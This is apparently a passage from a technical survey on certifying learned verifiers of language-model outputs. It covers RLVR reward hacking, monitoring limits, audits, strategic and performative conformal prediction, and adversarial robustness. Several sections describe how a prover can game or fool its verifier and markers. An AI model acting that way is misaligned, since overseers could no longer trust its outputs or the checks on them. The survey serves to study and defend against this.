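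These experiments differ from ordinary verification because six unanimous voices apply more pressure than one prover usually can, and because the messages gave no reasons. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models with less pressure. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, one wrong peer reversed 11.2 per cent of a model's correct answers, and four unanimous peers reversed 22.8 per cent. A one-line reason made the peers slightly more persuasive, while a claim of certainty made them less so. A verifier that always reads the prover's arguments also has an advantage over the models in Hu and Su's tests, because its calibration set already reflects ordinary arguments. Its guarantee may fail, however, if the arguments become more persuasive after calibration.

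An operator can measure this weakness in advance. Hu and Su ranked six models by how often unanimous peers changed their answers. This ranking largely predicted which models would lose the most coverage, but the models' confidence without peers did not. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B were about equally confident alone, yet the peers' messages lowered the probability of the correct option by 0.15 for Gemma and 0.75 for Qwen.

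### Training on the verifier's verdicts

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to improve reasoning in mathematics and code. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, and the verifier gives a reward of 1 to those it accepts and 0 to the rest. An incorrect solution that the verifier accepts therefore gets the same reward as a correct one. Each update makes the rewarded solutions more likely.

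Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in such training and found that the kind of error mattered more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, since the prover cannot learn to cause them. In one study, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 5 to 72 per cent when the rewards on 40 per cent of questions were reversed, compared with 76 per cent when none were reversed. In another, accuracy fell from 86 to 0.6 per cent when the verifier also rewarded any response containing a particular word. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) likewise found that the false acceptance rate at the start of training does not by itself explain the outcome. A certificate has the same limitation, because it bounds only how often errors occurred before training and does not distinguish between kinds of error.

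Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition under which accepted errors take over. They divide the prover's responses into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and responses that the verifier does not accept (N), and they assume that the verifier accepts every correct response. Let p be the acceptance rate and q the selective error. The average reward is p, but the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). Correctness therefore falls while the reward rises if

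p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p).

To find when q grows, let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of each group's log-probability, meaning the directions in which a small change to the prover's parameters raises it fastest. With exact gradients and very small steps, selective error grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative, and it is larger when accepted errors already make up more of the rewarded responses. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over unaccepted ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. This could happen if, for example, a confident style is more common in correct solutions than in unaccepted ones, and most common in accepted errors.

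In the simplest case, the prover chooses among three responses, one of each kind, with a separate parameter for each. The condition then reduces to q > 1/2, so training would reduce a selective error of 5 per cent. In a simulation where responses shared parameters, the starting threshold for q was 25 per cent. Correctness rose throughout training when q started at 10 per cent, rose and then fell when it started at 30 per cent, and fell from the beginning when it started at 50 per cent. Changing only the features of the unaccepted responses could make the first term positive, and selective error would then start to grow from any level above zero. A certificate that q is at most 5 per cent therefore doesn't show whether training will reduce selective error or increase it.

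### Why the training record cannot reveal the errors

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record, which contains every problem, response, verdict and parameter update, is not enough to guarantee that accepted errors can be noticed. Suppose one labelling marks each accepted response as correct or wrong, and a second reverses every label. Training uses only the verdicts, so it produces the same record under both labellings.

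A monitor that reads only the record must give any accepted response the same label in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. It also cannot reliably detect whether errors exist, because the record would be the same if every accepted response were correct. It cannot guarantee that an update will reduce errors without losing correct responses, because an update that does so under one labelling does the opposite under the other. Penalties that keep the prover close to its starting point have the same limits, since they don't depend on the true labels either.

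The proof treats every labelling of the accepted responses as possible, including absurd ones. A monitor with some information about the task can rule out many of them, for example by checking the arithmetic in a solution. The theorem therefore shows that successful monitoring depends on information about correctness from outside the verifier's verdicts, not that monitoring fails in practice.

### Correcting training with audits

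Moya and colleagues get that information from audits, in which someone determines whether an accepted response is really correct. The correction works as follows:

1. Audit each accepted response with a known probability ρ.
2. Estimate the direction that would increase accepted errors, giving each audited error a weight of 1/ρ to stand in for those that nobody audited.
3. Remove the part of this direction that would also change the acceptance rate.
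4. Move the prover's parameters the opposite way, in addition to the ordinary training update.

Because of the third step, the correction doesn't immediately change total acceptance, so any drop in accepted errors is matched by an equal rise in accepted correct responses. Joint error falls if the correction outweighs the pressure from the verifier's reward. The theorem assumes that the audits cover all the prover's accepted errors, but partial audits can work if their correction points in a similar direction to that of full audits.

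The researchers tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, using a task of replacing digits according to given rules. The answer had 12 digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the reward. The table gives average results on test problems after 20 rounds of training.

| | Acceptance rate | Correct responses | Selective error |
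|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 56% |
| Verifier reward only | 99.4% | 2.2% | 98% |
| With audits of all accepted responses | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With audits of a quarter of them | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. The labels mattered more than the third step, since full auditing without that step reached 98.4 per cent correct, though progress was slower early on.

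This setting favoured audits because the researchers had first trained the model on examples that included copying the hint, which made more than half of the accepted responses errors at the start. If only 1 per cent had been errors, 72 audits would have had a 48 per cent chance of finding none. The audits also do not certify the final prover. Certifying a 5 per cent error target at δ = 0.10 requires at least 45 error-free accepted cases from one prover, but 72 audits per run come to fewer than four per round, and the prover changes each round.

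*Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies certificates during training. The method uses a verdict to update the prover, appeals to a second verifier, or abstains from updating. It uses labelled cases to certify that at most a chosen share of updates are in the wrong direction. A change to the prover or the verifier starts a new stage, which needs fresh labels and uses up part of δ. If no policy passes, the method makes no updates. The certificate's conditions held in 57 of 60 test runs.

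On grade-school mathematics problems with a target of 8 per cent, the method used 41 per cent of the proposed updates, and 7.0 per cent of those were harmful. If the calibration data showed the same rates, the paper's Hoeffding bound would require about 94,000 labelled cases at δ = 0.10, even with only one candidate policy. Training continually changes the prover, so a strict version of this rule would need new labels repeatedly.

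### Testing the verifier on an improved prover

Recalibrating on fresh outputs poses another problem when the prover has improved. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies tasks with two requirements, where one verifier checks only the first. In its mathematics example, a solution's answer must be boxed and correct, and the verifier checks only that it is boxed.

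Suppose an operator tests this verifier by its AUROC against overall success. Let w be the share of failed solutions that do meet the verifier's own requirement. Then

AUROC = (1 − w) × A_own + w × A_cross,

where A_own measures how well the score separates successes from solutions that fail the verifier's requirement, and A_cross how well it separates them from solutions that fail only the other one. A perfect box checker has A_own = 1 and A_cross = 0.5, because it gives the same score to every boxed solution. Its AUROC is therefore 1 − w/2.

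Training more than doubled the success rate in this example and taught the prover to box nearly every answer, which raised w from 0.16 to 0.96. That change would lower a perfect checker's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.52, and the learned verifier's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The learned verifier could still recognise a missing box almost perfectly (A_own = 0.995). Cieślak and Łubiński call this on-policy audit collapse. At w = 0.96, an AUROC of 0.51 is compatible with any A_own from 0 to 1, so the test no longer measures how well the verifier does its job. A worse box checker can even get a higher AUROC if its score happens to reflect whether the answer is right.

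An operator who sees the low figure may decide to retrain the verifier on the new prover's outputs. The researchers tried this with verifiers that checked whether programs for processing heart signals stayed within a device's time and memory limits. They used two provers, based on the language models Llama and Phi, and two types of verifier. The table gives each verifier's AUROC for its own requirement, measured on outputs the prover produced before it improved.

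| Retraining data | Neural network (Llama, Phi) | Decision trees (Llama, Phi) |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 |
| New outputs, labelled by overall success | 0.883, 0.908 | 0.567, 0.519 |
| New outputs, labelled by the verifier's own requirement | 0.999, 0.994 | 0.765, 1.000 |
| The same, plus an equal number of old outputs | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 |

Labelling by overall success did the most damage. Correct labels were not always enough, because the improved provers rarely broke the limits, so they supplied few examples of violations. Adding old outputs solved the problem. The study did not retrain any large language-model verifiers, which might forget less.

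Labelling more new outputs can substitute for keeping the old ones, but it takes many labels when w is high. The number of labelled failures needed to measure A_own grows in proportion to 1/(1 − w). Finding 50 failed solutions without a box requires labelling about 60 failures when w is 0.16 and about 1,250 when w is 0.96.

Setting a verifier's threshold therefore requires different data from testing or retraining it. A certificate for the current prover has to be based on that prover's fresh outputs, because adding old failures would break exchangeability. The certificate can be valid even if the verifier can no longer catch an error that the prover has stopped making. If a later update brings the error back, the verifier may accept it. An operator can guard against this by keeping a separate archive of old failures and running every new version of the verifier on it. If the verifier accepts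 none of 22 failures of one kind, drawn independently from the same source, its false acceptance rate on failures from that source is at most 10 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence.

The archive cannot replace fresh labels, because a better prover's remaining errors may be harder to catch. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose false acceptance rate rose from 32 to 83 per cent as the prover became stronger. If that verifier accepted 90 per cent of correct solutions and the prover's base error fell from 40 to 10 per cent, the selective error would be about 9 per cent. An operator who relied on the old false acceptance rate would expect about 4 per cent.

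## Guarantees that account for how the prover responds

Recalibrating on a new prover's outputs gives a valid certificate only until the prover adapts again. Some methods avoid this cycle by proving guarantees that account for the prover's response. They require the operator to know which changes the prover will make, how fast it reacts to a new verifier, or how probable each of its outputs is. Online learning doesn't require this knowledge, but someone has to keep grading the outputs the verifier accepts.

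### Modelling what the prover will change

*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) studies people who alter their data to get a favourable prediction, such as spammers who reword their emails. The operator specifies a set of possible alterations, none of which may change the true label. For a verifier, these could be rewrites that make a solution more convincing without making it more correct.

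Ordinary split conformal prediction computes one nonconformity score for each calibration case. In the strategic version, the operator applies every alteration in the set to each calibration case and keeps the highest score. The threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these worst-case scores. If the unaltered cases are exchangeable, their worst-case scores are too. By the rank argument, the new case's worst-case score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, the prediction set contains the true label whichever alteration in the set the person chose.

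The operator has to predict the alterations. One approach assumes that people pick the change with the greatest benefit minus cost. Another simulates a search in which a person tries several random changes at each step and keeps the best. Csillag and his co-authors tested both on three data sets with a coverage target of 90 per cent. Standard conformal prediction's coverage fell to between 15 and 76 per cent, while the strategic version's stayed between 87 and 92 per cent.

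With an ordinary spam model, the prediction sets also grew by an average of 1.06 labels, although there were only two possible labels. If most of the standard sets contained one label, most of the new ones contained both, and a verifier that acts only on single labels would have abstained on most emails. Training the model on altered data reduced the increase to 0.38 labels.

If the real alteration is not in the set, coverage falls by at most the average total variation distance between it and the closest modelled alteration. But if both alterations are deterministic, this distance is 1 wherever they differ, so the bound is often useless. In the experiments, coverage could fall below the target when people searched for more steps than the operator had modelled. It stayed at or above the target only if the modelled search was so long that further steps made little difference.

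This is a serious weakness against a capable prover. Csillag and colleagues suggest simulating people's behaviour with a language model, but a stronger prover may find rewrites that the simulator misses. The theorem also does not cover a prover that submits a different wrong solution instead of rewording the one it has.

### Limiting how fast the prover reacts

Performative prediction is the study of predictors whose use changes the data. For example, a bank's lending rule affects who gets a loan and therefore who defaults. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) considers an operator who keeps retraining a predictor until it stops changing. The equilibrium predictor f* is the best one for the data that its own use produces, and the goal is prediction sets that are valid at this equilibrium.

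Let D(f) be the distribution of cases when the operator uses predictor f. The constant L limits how fast this distribution moves. For every pair of predictors f and g,

TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L · d(f, g),

where TV is the total variation distance and d is a chosen measure of distance between predictors. Suppose a bank lends to everyone whose credit score is above a threshold between 0 and 1, and a loan changes a person's chance of default by 20 percentage points. Moving the threshold affects only the people between the old and new values. If a move of 0.01 affects at most 3 per cent of applicants, the distribution changes by at most 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006, so L is 0.6.

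Suppose retraining has produced a predictor f̂ at distance ε from f*. The operator collects a fresh calibration set from D(f̂) and applies split conformal prediction. The proof of the transfer bound is short:

1. By the rank argument, set coverage under D(f̂) is at least 1 − α.
2. For any fixed calibration set, replacing D(f̂) with D(f*) changes the probability that the prediction set contains the true label by at most TV(D(f̂), D(f*)).
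3. By the definition of L, this distance is at most Lε. Averaging over calibration sets, coverage at equilibrium is at least 1 − α − Lε.

With L = 0.6 and ε = 0.05, the loss is at most 3 percentage points. The same shift could raise selective error by 6 percentage points for a verifier with a fixed threshold that accepts half of all cases.

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that when L is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee a valid set that excludes any label. Their example has a single input and two labels, 0 and 1, and the predictor is an estimate θ of the probability of label 1. For a small e, the true probability is θ + e in one world, capped at 1 − e, and θ − e in the other, with a minimum of e. The true probability moves one for one with the estimate, so L is 1.

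Retraining drives the estimate up in the first world until almost every label is 1, and down in the second until almost every label is 0. The only valid single-label set is {1} in the first world and {0} in the second. But for any estimate, the two probabilities differ by at most 2e. If e is small enough compared with 1/n, n cases are not enough to distinguish the two worlds reliably.

The theorem concerns the particular set that a procedure returns. A procedure that returns one arbitrary label 10 per cent of the time and both labels otherwise is useless, but its average coverage is at least 90 per cent for any L.

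Suppose L is below 1 and the probability of label 1 is a + Lθ, where θ is the estimate. At equilibrium the estimate equals the probability, so θ = a/(1 − L). An error of h in estimating a therefore moves the equilibrium by h/(1 − L). Statistical errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, so keeping the same accuracy at equilibrium takes about 1/(1 − L)² times as many cases as when L = 0. That is 4 times as many at L = 0.5 and 100 times as many at L = 0.9.

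In simulations with L up to 0.7, Mahrous and Di Pietro measured how many cases it took to bring the shortfall in coverage below 2 percentage points. Their fitted formula, 107/(1 − L)² + 97, gives about 200 cases at L = 0 and 1,290 at L = 0.7. The increase is sixfold, rather than the elevenfold that 1/(1 − L)² alone would give, because the constant term of 97 cases does not depend on L.

The value of L also depends on the units of d. If the bank expresses its threshold as a percentage instead of a fraction, L falls from 0.6 to 0.006. The product Lε stays the same, so the transfer bound does not change. But a critical value of 1 makes sense only if the units of d match those of the response, as they do when the predictor is a probability.

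**Lowering the threshold in steps.** Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, show how to reach a useful threshold without exceeding the error target on the way. The operator starts by accepting nothing. At each step, the operator labels n cases submitted under the current threshold λ and chooses the lowest new threshold λ′ for which

observed joint error at λ′ + statistical margin + τ(λ − λ′) ≤ α.

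The last term accounts for the prover's response. The constant τ must be at least γ, the maximum rate at which changes in the submissions can shift the loss distribution as the operator moves the threshold. If it is, then with probability at least 1 − δ the joint error is at most α at every threshold the operator sets. With a 5 per cent target, a margin of 2 percentage points and τ = 1, the threshold can fall by at most 0.03 in one step.

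Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated loan applicants who improved their scores when doing so would get them accepted. The method kept joint error within its 30 per cent target when τ was at least γ. The target was loose, since half of the applicants in the data had serious payment problems, so accepting everyone would have given a joint error of 50 per cent.

Suppose a prover rewrites every solution until its score just clears the threshold. When the threshold is 0.80, all the scores lie between 0.80 and 0.81. If the operator raises it to 0.81, all the scores lie above 0.81. The two distributions do not overlap, so the total variation distance between them is 1. The threshold moved by 0.01, so L is at least 1/0.01 = 100.

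The condition in Li and colleagues also fails unless τ is large. At a threshold of 0.81, the verifier accepts none of the old submissions and all of the new ones. If 20 per cent of the new submissions are wrong, joint error rises from 0 to 20 per cent, so τ must be at least 20. This reduces the largest possible step in the earlier example from 0.03 to 0.0015. A slow reaction is plausible for a large population of applicants for whom changing takes some effort or money, but not for one prover that optimises against the verifier.

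### Using the prover's probabilities

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, study the case where an engineer trains a model on measured proteins and uses it to design a new one. They call this feedback covariate shift. The training data determine the distribution of the new input, so ordinary reweighting for covariate shift does not apply, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same.

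Their method weights each training case by its own density ratio. For case i, the engineer works out which design distribution would have resulted if case i and the new case had swapped places. The weight is proportional to case i's density under that distribution divided by its density under the original one. With these weights, set coverage meets its target for any model, provided the original data could have included every possible design. A simpler option is to calibrate on cases that played no part in the design, which reduces the problem to ordinary covariate shift.

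Both options require the two densities. An engineer often knows them, having chosen the design procedure. In their experiments, Fannjiang and colleagues drew proteins with probability proportional to exp(κ × predicted quality), where κ sets the strength of selection.

If a prover favoured high-scoring solutions in the same way, the density ratio would depend only on the verifier's score and a constant for each problem. Stronger selection makes the weights more uneven. If the constants are equal and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the effective size of a calibration set of 1,000 cases is about 330 at κ = 6 and 40 at κ = 50.

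**Conformal Policy Control.** These weights describe the uncertainty for a given prover. If the operator uses the results to choose a prover, the choice itself depends on the data and invalidates the guarantee. Prinster and colleagues make this choice part of the calibration. They call a prover's rule for assigning probabilities to outputs a policy. The method starts with a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is already at most α, and an optimised policy π whose risk is unknown. It combines them into

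π_β(a | x) ∝ min( π(a | x), β π₀(a | x) ),

where a is an output, x is a problem and β limits how far the optimised policy may depart from the safe one. A small β gives the safe policy, and a large β gives the optimised one.

Suppose 2.5 per cent of the safe prover's solutions are wrong but accepted, compared with 60 per cent of the optimised prover's. Suppose also that the ratio π/π₀ has one value for all wrong but accepted solutions and another for all other solutions. The combined policy then has the following joint error.

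| β | Joint error |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5% |
| 0.84 | 5% |
| 1 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 24 | 60% |

At β = 4 the joint error is eight times that of the safe prover, because the probabilities must be rescaled to add up to 1 after capping. The cap therefore does not limit the increase to a factor of β, whereas best-of-n selection increases the error by at most a factor of n.

In practice the operator does not know these error rates and must choose β from labelled outputs of the safe prover:

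1. Give each calibration output a loss, such as 1 if it is wrong and accepted and 0 otherwise.
2. Start with the smallest β, which gives the safe policy.
3. Weight each output by π_β/π₀ and compute the weighted average loss. Include one hypothetical new case with the largest possible loss and weight.
4. If the average is at most α, increase β and repeat step 3. Otherwise stop and keep the last β that passed.

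The system uses rejection sampling to generate an output from π_β. It draws an output from the safe prover, keeps it with probability min(1, π/(βπ₀)), and otherwise draws again. When β is large, the system can sample more efficiently by drawing from the optimised prover and keeping the output with probability min(1, βπ₀/π). Neither version requires computing the normalising constant of π_β.

Let B be the largest possible loss. The theorem guarantees an expected loss of at most

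α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε bounds the average relative difference between the values of β that the procedure finds after leaving out one case or another. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 5.95 per cent. It is an average over problems and calibration sets, and it assumes that the mix of problems stays the same. The exact weights become too expensive to compute over several rounds, so the experiments used approximations.

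In one experiment, an algorithm chose which cases to label next from data on robot arms, aircraft noise and health care, with some cases off limits. The method kept violations at the 20 per cent target while the model's predictions improved. In another, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in an artificial test modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80 per cent of its proposals soon violated the constraints. Limits somewhat above 60 per cent led to slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Such limits are far looser than most verifiers need, and neither experiment involved a prover trained to fool a learned verifier.

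**Known probabilities and a safe prover.** An operator who runs both the safe prover and the optimised one can compute the probability that each assigns to any text. The owner of an outside prover may not reveal its probabilities and can ignore the rejection sampling. Even with full access, the ratio between the two provers' probabilities becomes extreme for long solutions. If each of 500 words is 2 per cent more probable under the optimised prover than under the safe one, the solution is about 20,000 times as probable. Rejection sampling may then discard almost everything the optimised prover writes.

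An operator who has already certified an older model on the same problems can use it as the safe prover, but for harder problems there may be no such model. A prover that always declines to answer is safe, but its outputs contain no solutions to reweight. The safe prover must sometimes produce the kinds of solution that the new prover tends to produce, but a capable new prover may often produce solutions that the older model almost never does.

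### Learning from labels on accepted work

The online method of Lee and colleagues learns a random threshold from labels on accepted answers. It makes no assumption about the prover's probabilities or how quickly the prover reacts, and requires only that the prover cannot predict the threshold for each case.

Let H be the number of thresholds on the grid, T the number of rounds and A the share of cases accepted. With probability at least 1 − δ,

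(wrong acceptances − α × acceptances)/T ≤ A/√T + (1 + 1/√T) · [4√(ln H/T) + (1/T + 1/√(T ln H)) · ln(2/δ)].

Dividing by A gives a limit on how far selective error can exceed α. With 1,000 thresholds, δ = 0.10 and half the cases accepted, the limit is about 14 percentage points after 30,000 rounds and 1 point after about 6 million. If the algorithm did not reuse each label for other thresholds, the main term would be √H times as large, or about 32 times as large with 1,000 thresholds.

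The algorithm did better in tests than this bound suggests. In one test, a language model acted as the adversary and chose questions for GPT-5.4 after seeing the algorithm's past decisions. The adversary began with hard questions, which made the algorithm abstain more often. It then mixed in easy questions on which GPT-5.4 had low confidence and hard ones on which GPT-5.4 was overconfident. Over 15,000 rounds, the algorithm still brought selective error below its 20 per cent target.

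Another test, with a target selective error of 10 per cent, mixed trivia questions with harder questions that people had typed into Google. When 80 per cent of the questions were the harder kind, selective error was still 13.8 per cent after 60,000 rounds. Across the mixes, selective error was about 16 to 21 per cent on the harder questions and 5 to 7 per cent on the trivia. The guarantee covers only the whole stream, so a prover can meet the target overall while making many more errors on one kind of problem.

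The guarantee also assumes that the labels are correct. In most of these tests, they came from a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, which agreed with human markers on about 92 per cent of answers in a separate check. If 8 per cent of all accepted answers are wrong but marked correct, the true selective error can reach 13 per cent when the target is 5 per cent. A capable prover can also cause such mistakes, for example by writing explanations that persuade both the marker and the verifier. Labels are more likely to be correct when the marker has an independent check, such as measuring whether a designed protein works.

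## Conformal prediction against perturbed test inputs

An operator who cannot predict how a prover will respond may still be able to limit what the prover can change. Research on adversarial examples usually assumes such a limit. The adversary starts from an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and may replace it with any point in a surrounding perturbation set. A conformal guarantee can then hold whichever point the adversary picks.

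### The threat and the basic repair

Let x be the clean test input and y its true label. The pair (x, y) is exchangeable with the calibration cases, but the verifier receives only x̃, which the adversary chooses from the perturbation set B(x). For images, B(x) usually contains every image within Euclidean distance r of x. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.14 allows a change of about 36 levels out of 255 in one colour value of one pixel, or a change of the same Euclidean size spread over the whole image. An invisible change does not alter the true label.

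Perturbing test inputs is enough to break the coverage guarantee of split conformal prediction. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) attacked a classifier of small images whose prediction sets were calibrated to contain the true label 90 per cent of the time. Under attack, the sets contained it only about 30 per cent of the time.

The basic repair is the one that strategic conformal prediction uses for a list of possible alterations, which is to plan for the worst score in the set. Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, prove that it works at either of two stages:

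- **At calibration.** The operator sets the threshold from the highest nonconformity score that each calibration case's true label gets anywhere in B(xᵢ), and the proof is the same as for the strategic version.
- **At test time.** The operator keeps the ordinary threshold but gives each label its lowest score over all the inputs that could have been the clean original. The true original is one of them, so whenever ordinary conformal prediction would have included the true label for x, the new set includes it for x̃.

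The set of possible originals can differ in kind from the set of possible attacks. For example, if the adversary inserts words, the operator has to consider deleting words from the input received. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, call the set of possible originals the inverted ball.

The test-time repair also keeps a verifier's joint error bounded. Suppose the verifier in the running example accepts a solution only if every possible original would score at least 0.8. An altered wrong solution can then pass only if its original would have passed too, so at most 25 in 1,000 solutions are both wrong and accepted. The repair does not bound selective error in the same way. An adversary could leave those 25 unchanged and alter the 475 right solutions so that the verifier abstains on them, and every accepted solution would then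 be wrong.

Attacks that force abstention already exist for images. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025) search for the small change to an image that makes its prediction set as large as possible. The attacker does not need to know the operator's coverage target. Training on images altered this way made the sets smaller, but robust coverage alone does not limit their size.

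### Bounding the worst score

Finding the exact worst score of a large neural network over a continuous set of perturbed inputs is usually infeasible, so practical methods compute a bound on it. A loose bound keeps the guarantee valid but adds labels to the prediction set.

**Averaging over noise.** Gendler and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and averages the results. The noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap heavily, so their averages cannot differ by much, whatever the network does. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the nonconformity score s lies between 0 and 1, the smoothed score is

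S(x, y) = Φ⁻¹( average of s(x + noise, y) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Moving the input by a distance r changes S by at most r/σ. In other words, S is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, and the operator can allow for the attack by raising the threshold by r/σ. For example, with r = σ/4, an average score of 0.50 can rise to at most 0.60.

The proof needs the exact average, but a program can only estimate it from a finite number of noisy copies. Gendler and colleagues left a bound on this sampling error to future work. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, point out that the guarantee is invalid in practice without one. Their corrected method, RSCP+, treats the estimate itself as the score. It allows for an error of

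√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

at the clean input and again at the attacked one, where N is the number of noisy copies and β is the probability that each allowance is too small. It also calibrates for a coverage of 1 − α + 2β to make up for those failures. With β = 0.001, the allowance is 0.12 for 256 copies and 0.019 for 10,000.

These additions often made the prediction set include every label. Yan and colleagues rescaled the scores and trained the classifier to produce smaller sets, which reduced set size by a factor of up to 4.4 on CIFAR-10 and 16.9 on ImageNet.

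Jeary and colleagues avoid sampling by using neural-network verification. A verification program tracks the range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer to find a range that must contain the output. This works for several ways of measuring distance and for numerical predictions as well as labels. However, the program needs the network's weights, and on large networks it either is slow or gives loose bounds. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, could not run the method on ImageNet.

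Massena and colleagues build networks whose outputs cannot change faster than their inputs. If the network has Lipschitz constant Lₙ and the score function has constant Lₛ, an attack of size r changes the score by at most LₙLₛr. Computing this bound takes one multiplication and no extra runs of the network. On ImageNet, with an attack radius of 0.02 and a coverage target of 90 per cent, their prediction sets contained 111 labels on average and took 0.012 seconds per image to compute. An older smoothing method that used 1,024 noisy copies of each image took 7.9 seconds per image and returned all 1,000 labels.

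A set of 111 labels is still large, and its 97.4 per cent coverage shows the bound was looser than necessary. The approach also requires a specially built network. Massena and colleagues note that networks based on attention, the mechanism in most language models, are generally not Lipschitz continuous, so the method cannot be applied directly to a language-model verifier.

They also correct another result by Gendler and colleagues, a lower bound on the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction under attack. The original bound was too optimistic because of how it reused the calibration data. The corrected bound uses a separate labelled sample and holds for every attack size at once, so an operator can keep the small prediction sets from the ordinary method and report how far their coverage could fall.

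Zargarbashi and Bojchevski return to smoothing but count noisy copies that pass a threshold instead of averaging their scores. Their method, BinCP, includes a label if at least a share p of the noisy copies have a nonconformity score at or below a calibrated threshold. An attack of size r can lower that share from p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), so the operator requires only this lower share. With p = 0.6 and r = σ/4, the requirement falls to about 50 per cent. The operator calculates this bound once for all inputs, whereas earlier methods needed a separate calculation for each calibration or test case.

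Counts also allow the exact binomial bound, which is tighter than the allowance in RSCP+. On CIFAR-10, about 150 noisy copies were enough to give small prediction sets, whereas the best earlier method's sets grew sharply when it used fewer than 2,000 copies. On ImageNet, the earlier method returned every label at a 90 per cent coverage target even with 2,000 copies, so the researchers compared set sizes at 85 per cent.

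### One noisy copy

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, need only one noisy copy of each input. Their method, RCP1, adds a fresh draw of noise to every calibration input and to the test input, then runs split conformal prediction as usual with a stricter target. The proof bounds the coverage itself and never bounds an individual score:

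1. Adding independent noise keeps the cases exchangeable, so the noisy clean input has coverage of at least 1 − α′, where α′ is the calibration error that the operator chooses.
2. Consider one clean input whose set contains the true label with probability b over the noise. After an attack of size r, that probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) − r/σ).
3. This function of b is convex, so its average over inputs is at least its value at the average b. Coverage under attack is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α′) − r/σ).

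To guarantee 90 per cent coverage under attack, the operator sets this expression equal to 0.90, which gives

1 − α′ = Φ(1.28 + r/σ).

The last column of the table gives the smallest calibration set for which the method can ever leave out a label.

| Radius as a multiple of the noise scale | Clean coverage needed | Calibration error allowed | Calibration cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 9 |
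| 0.25 | 93.7% | 6.3% | 15 |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 3.7% | 26 |
| 1 | 98.9% | 1.1% | 88 |
| 2 | 99.95% | 0.05% | 1,937 |

An attack that is small relative to the noise has little effect. When the attack is twice the noise scale, the operator must miss no more than about one clean label in 1,900, so a verifier with two labels would have to return both for all but the clearest cases. Adding noise reduces the ratio of attack size to noise, but it also hides details that the classifier needs.

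Zargarbashi and colleagues estimate that processing 5,000 ImageNet images with a large vision model takes under 3 minutes with RCP1 and almost 6 hours with BinCP using 128 copies per image. The two methods gave sets of similar size when BinCP used roughly 64 to 128 copies. Sets from a single copy vary more between runs.

The guarantee also requires noise that the adversary cannot predict. If the noise is fixed, the adversary can choose an input that fails with that noise. An adversary who can resubmit gets a new draw each time, and randomised thresholds have the same weakness.

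### A gate that approves or abstains

The same approach extends to conformal risk control, which bounds an average loss. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use it to decide when to trust a classifier under attack. Their method, ProxC, either approves a prediction or abstains, and it bounds the probability that the attack has changed the prediction and ProxC still approves it.

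The usual way to make this decision is a robustness certificate, a proof that the prediction is the same everywhere in the perturbation set. With randomised smoothing, the proof takes about 2,000 runs of the network for each image. ProxC pays that cost only during calibration:

1. Run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled calibration inputs. The certified ones cannot lead to a false approval, because no allowed attack changes their predictions.
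2. Add one draw of noise to each input that failed, and record the network's confidence.
3. Choose the lowest confidence threshold that would approve few enough of these failures. For a target of α, the permitted rate is Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ), which allows for the attack.
4. At test time, add noise to the submitted input once and approve the prediction if the confidence is above the threshold.

The table gives results for a standard network on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and a target of 5 per cent. Each figure is a share of all the images.

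| Radius | Full certificate: certified | Full certificate: certified and correct | ProxC: approved | ProxC: approved and correct | ProxC: false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.3% |
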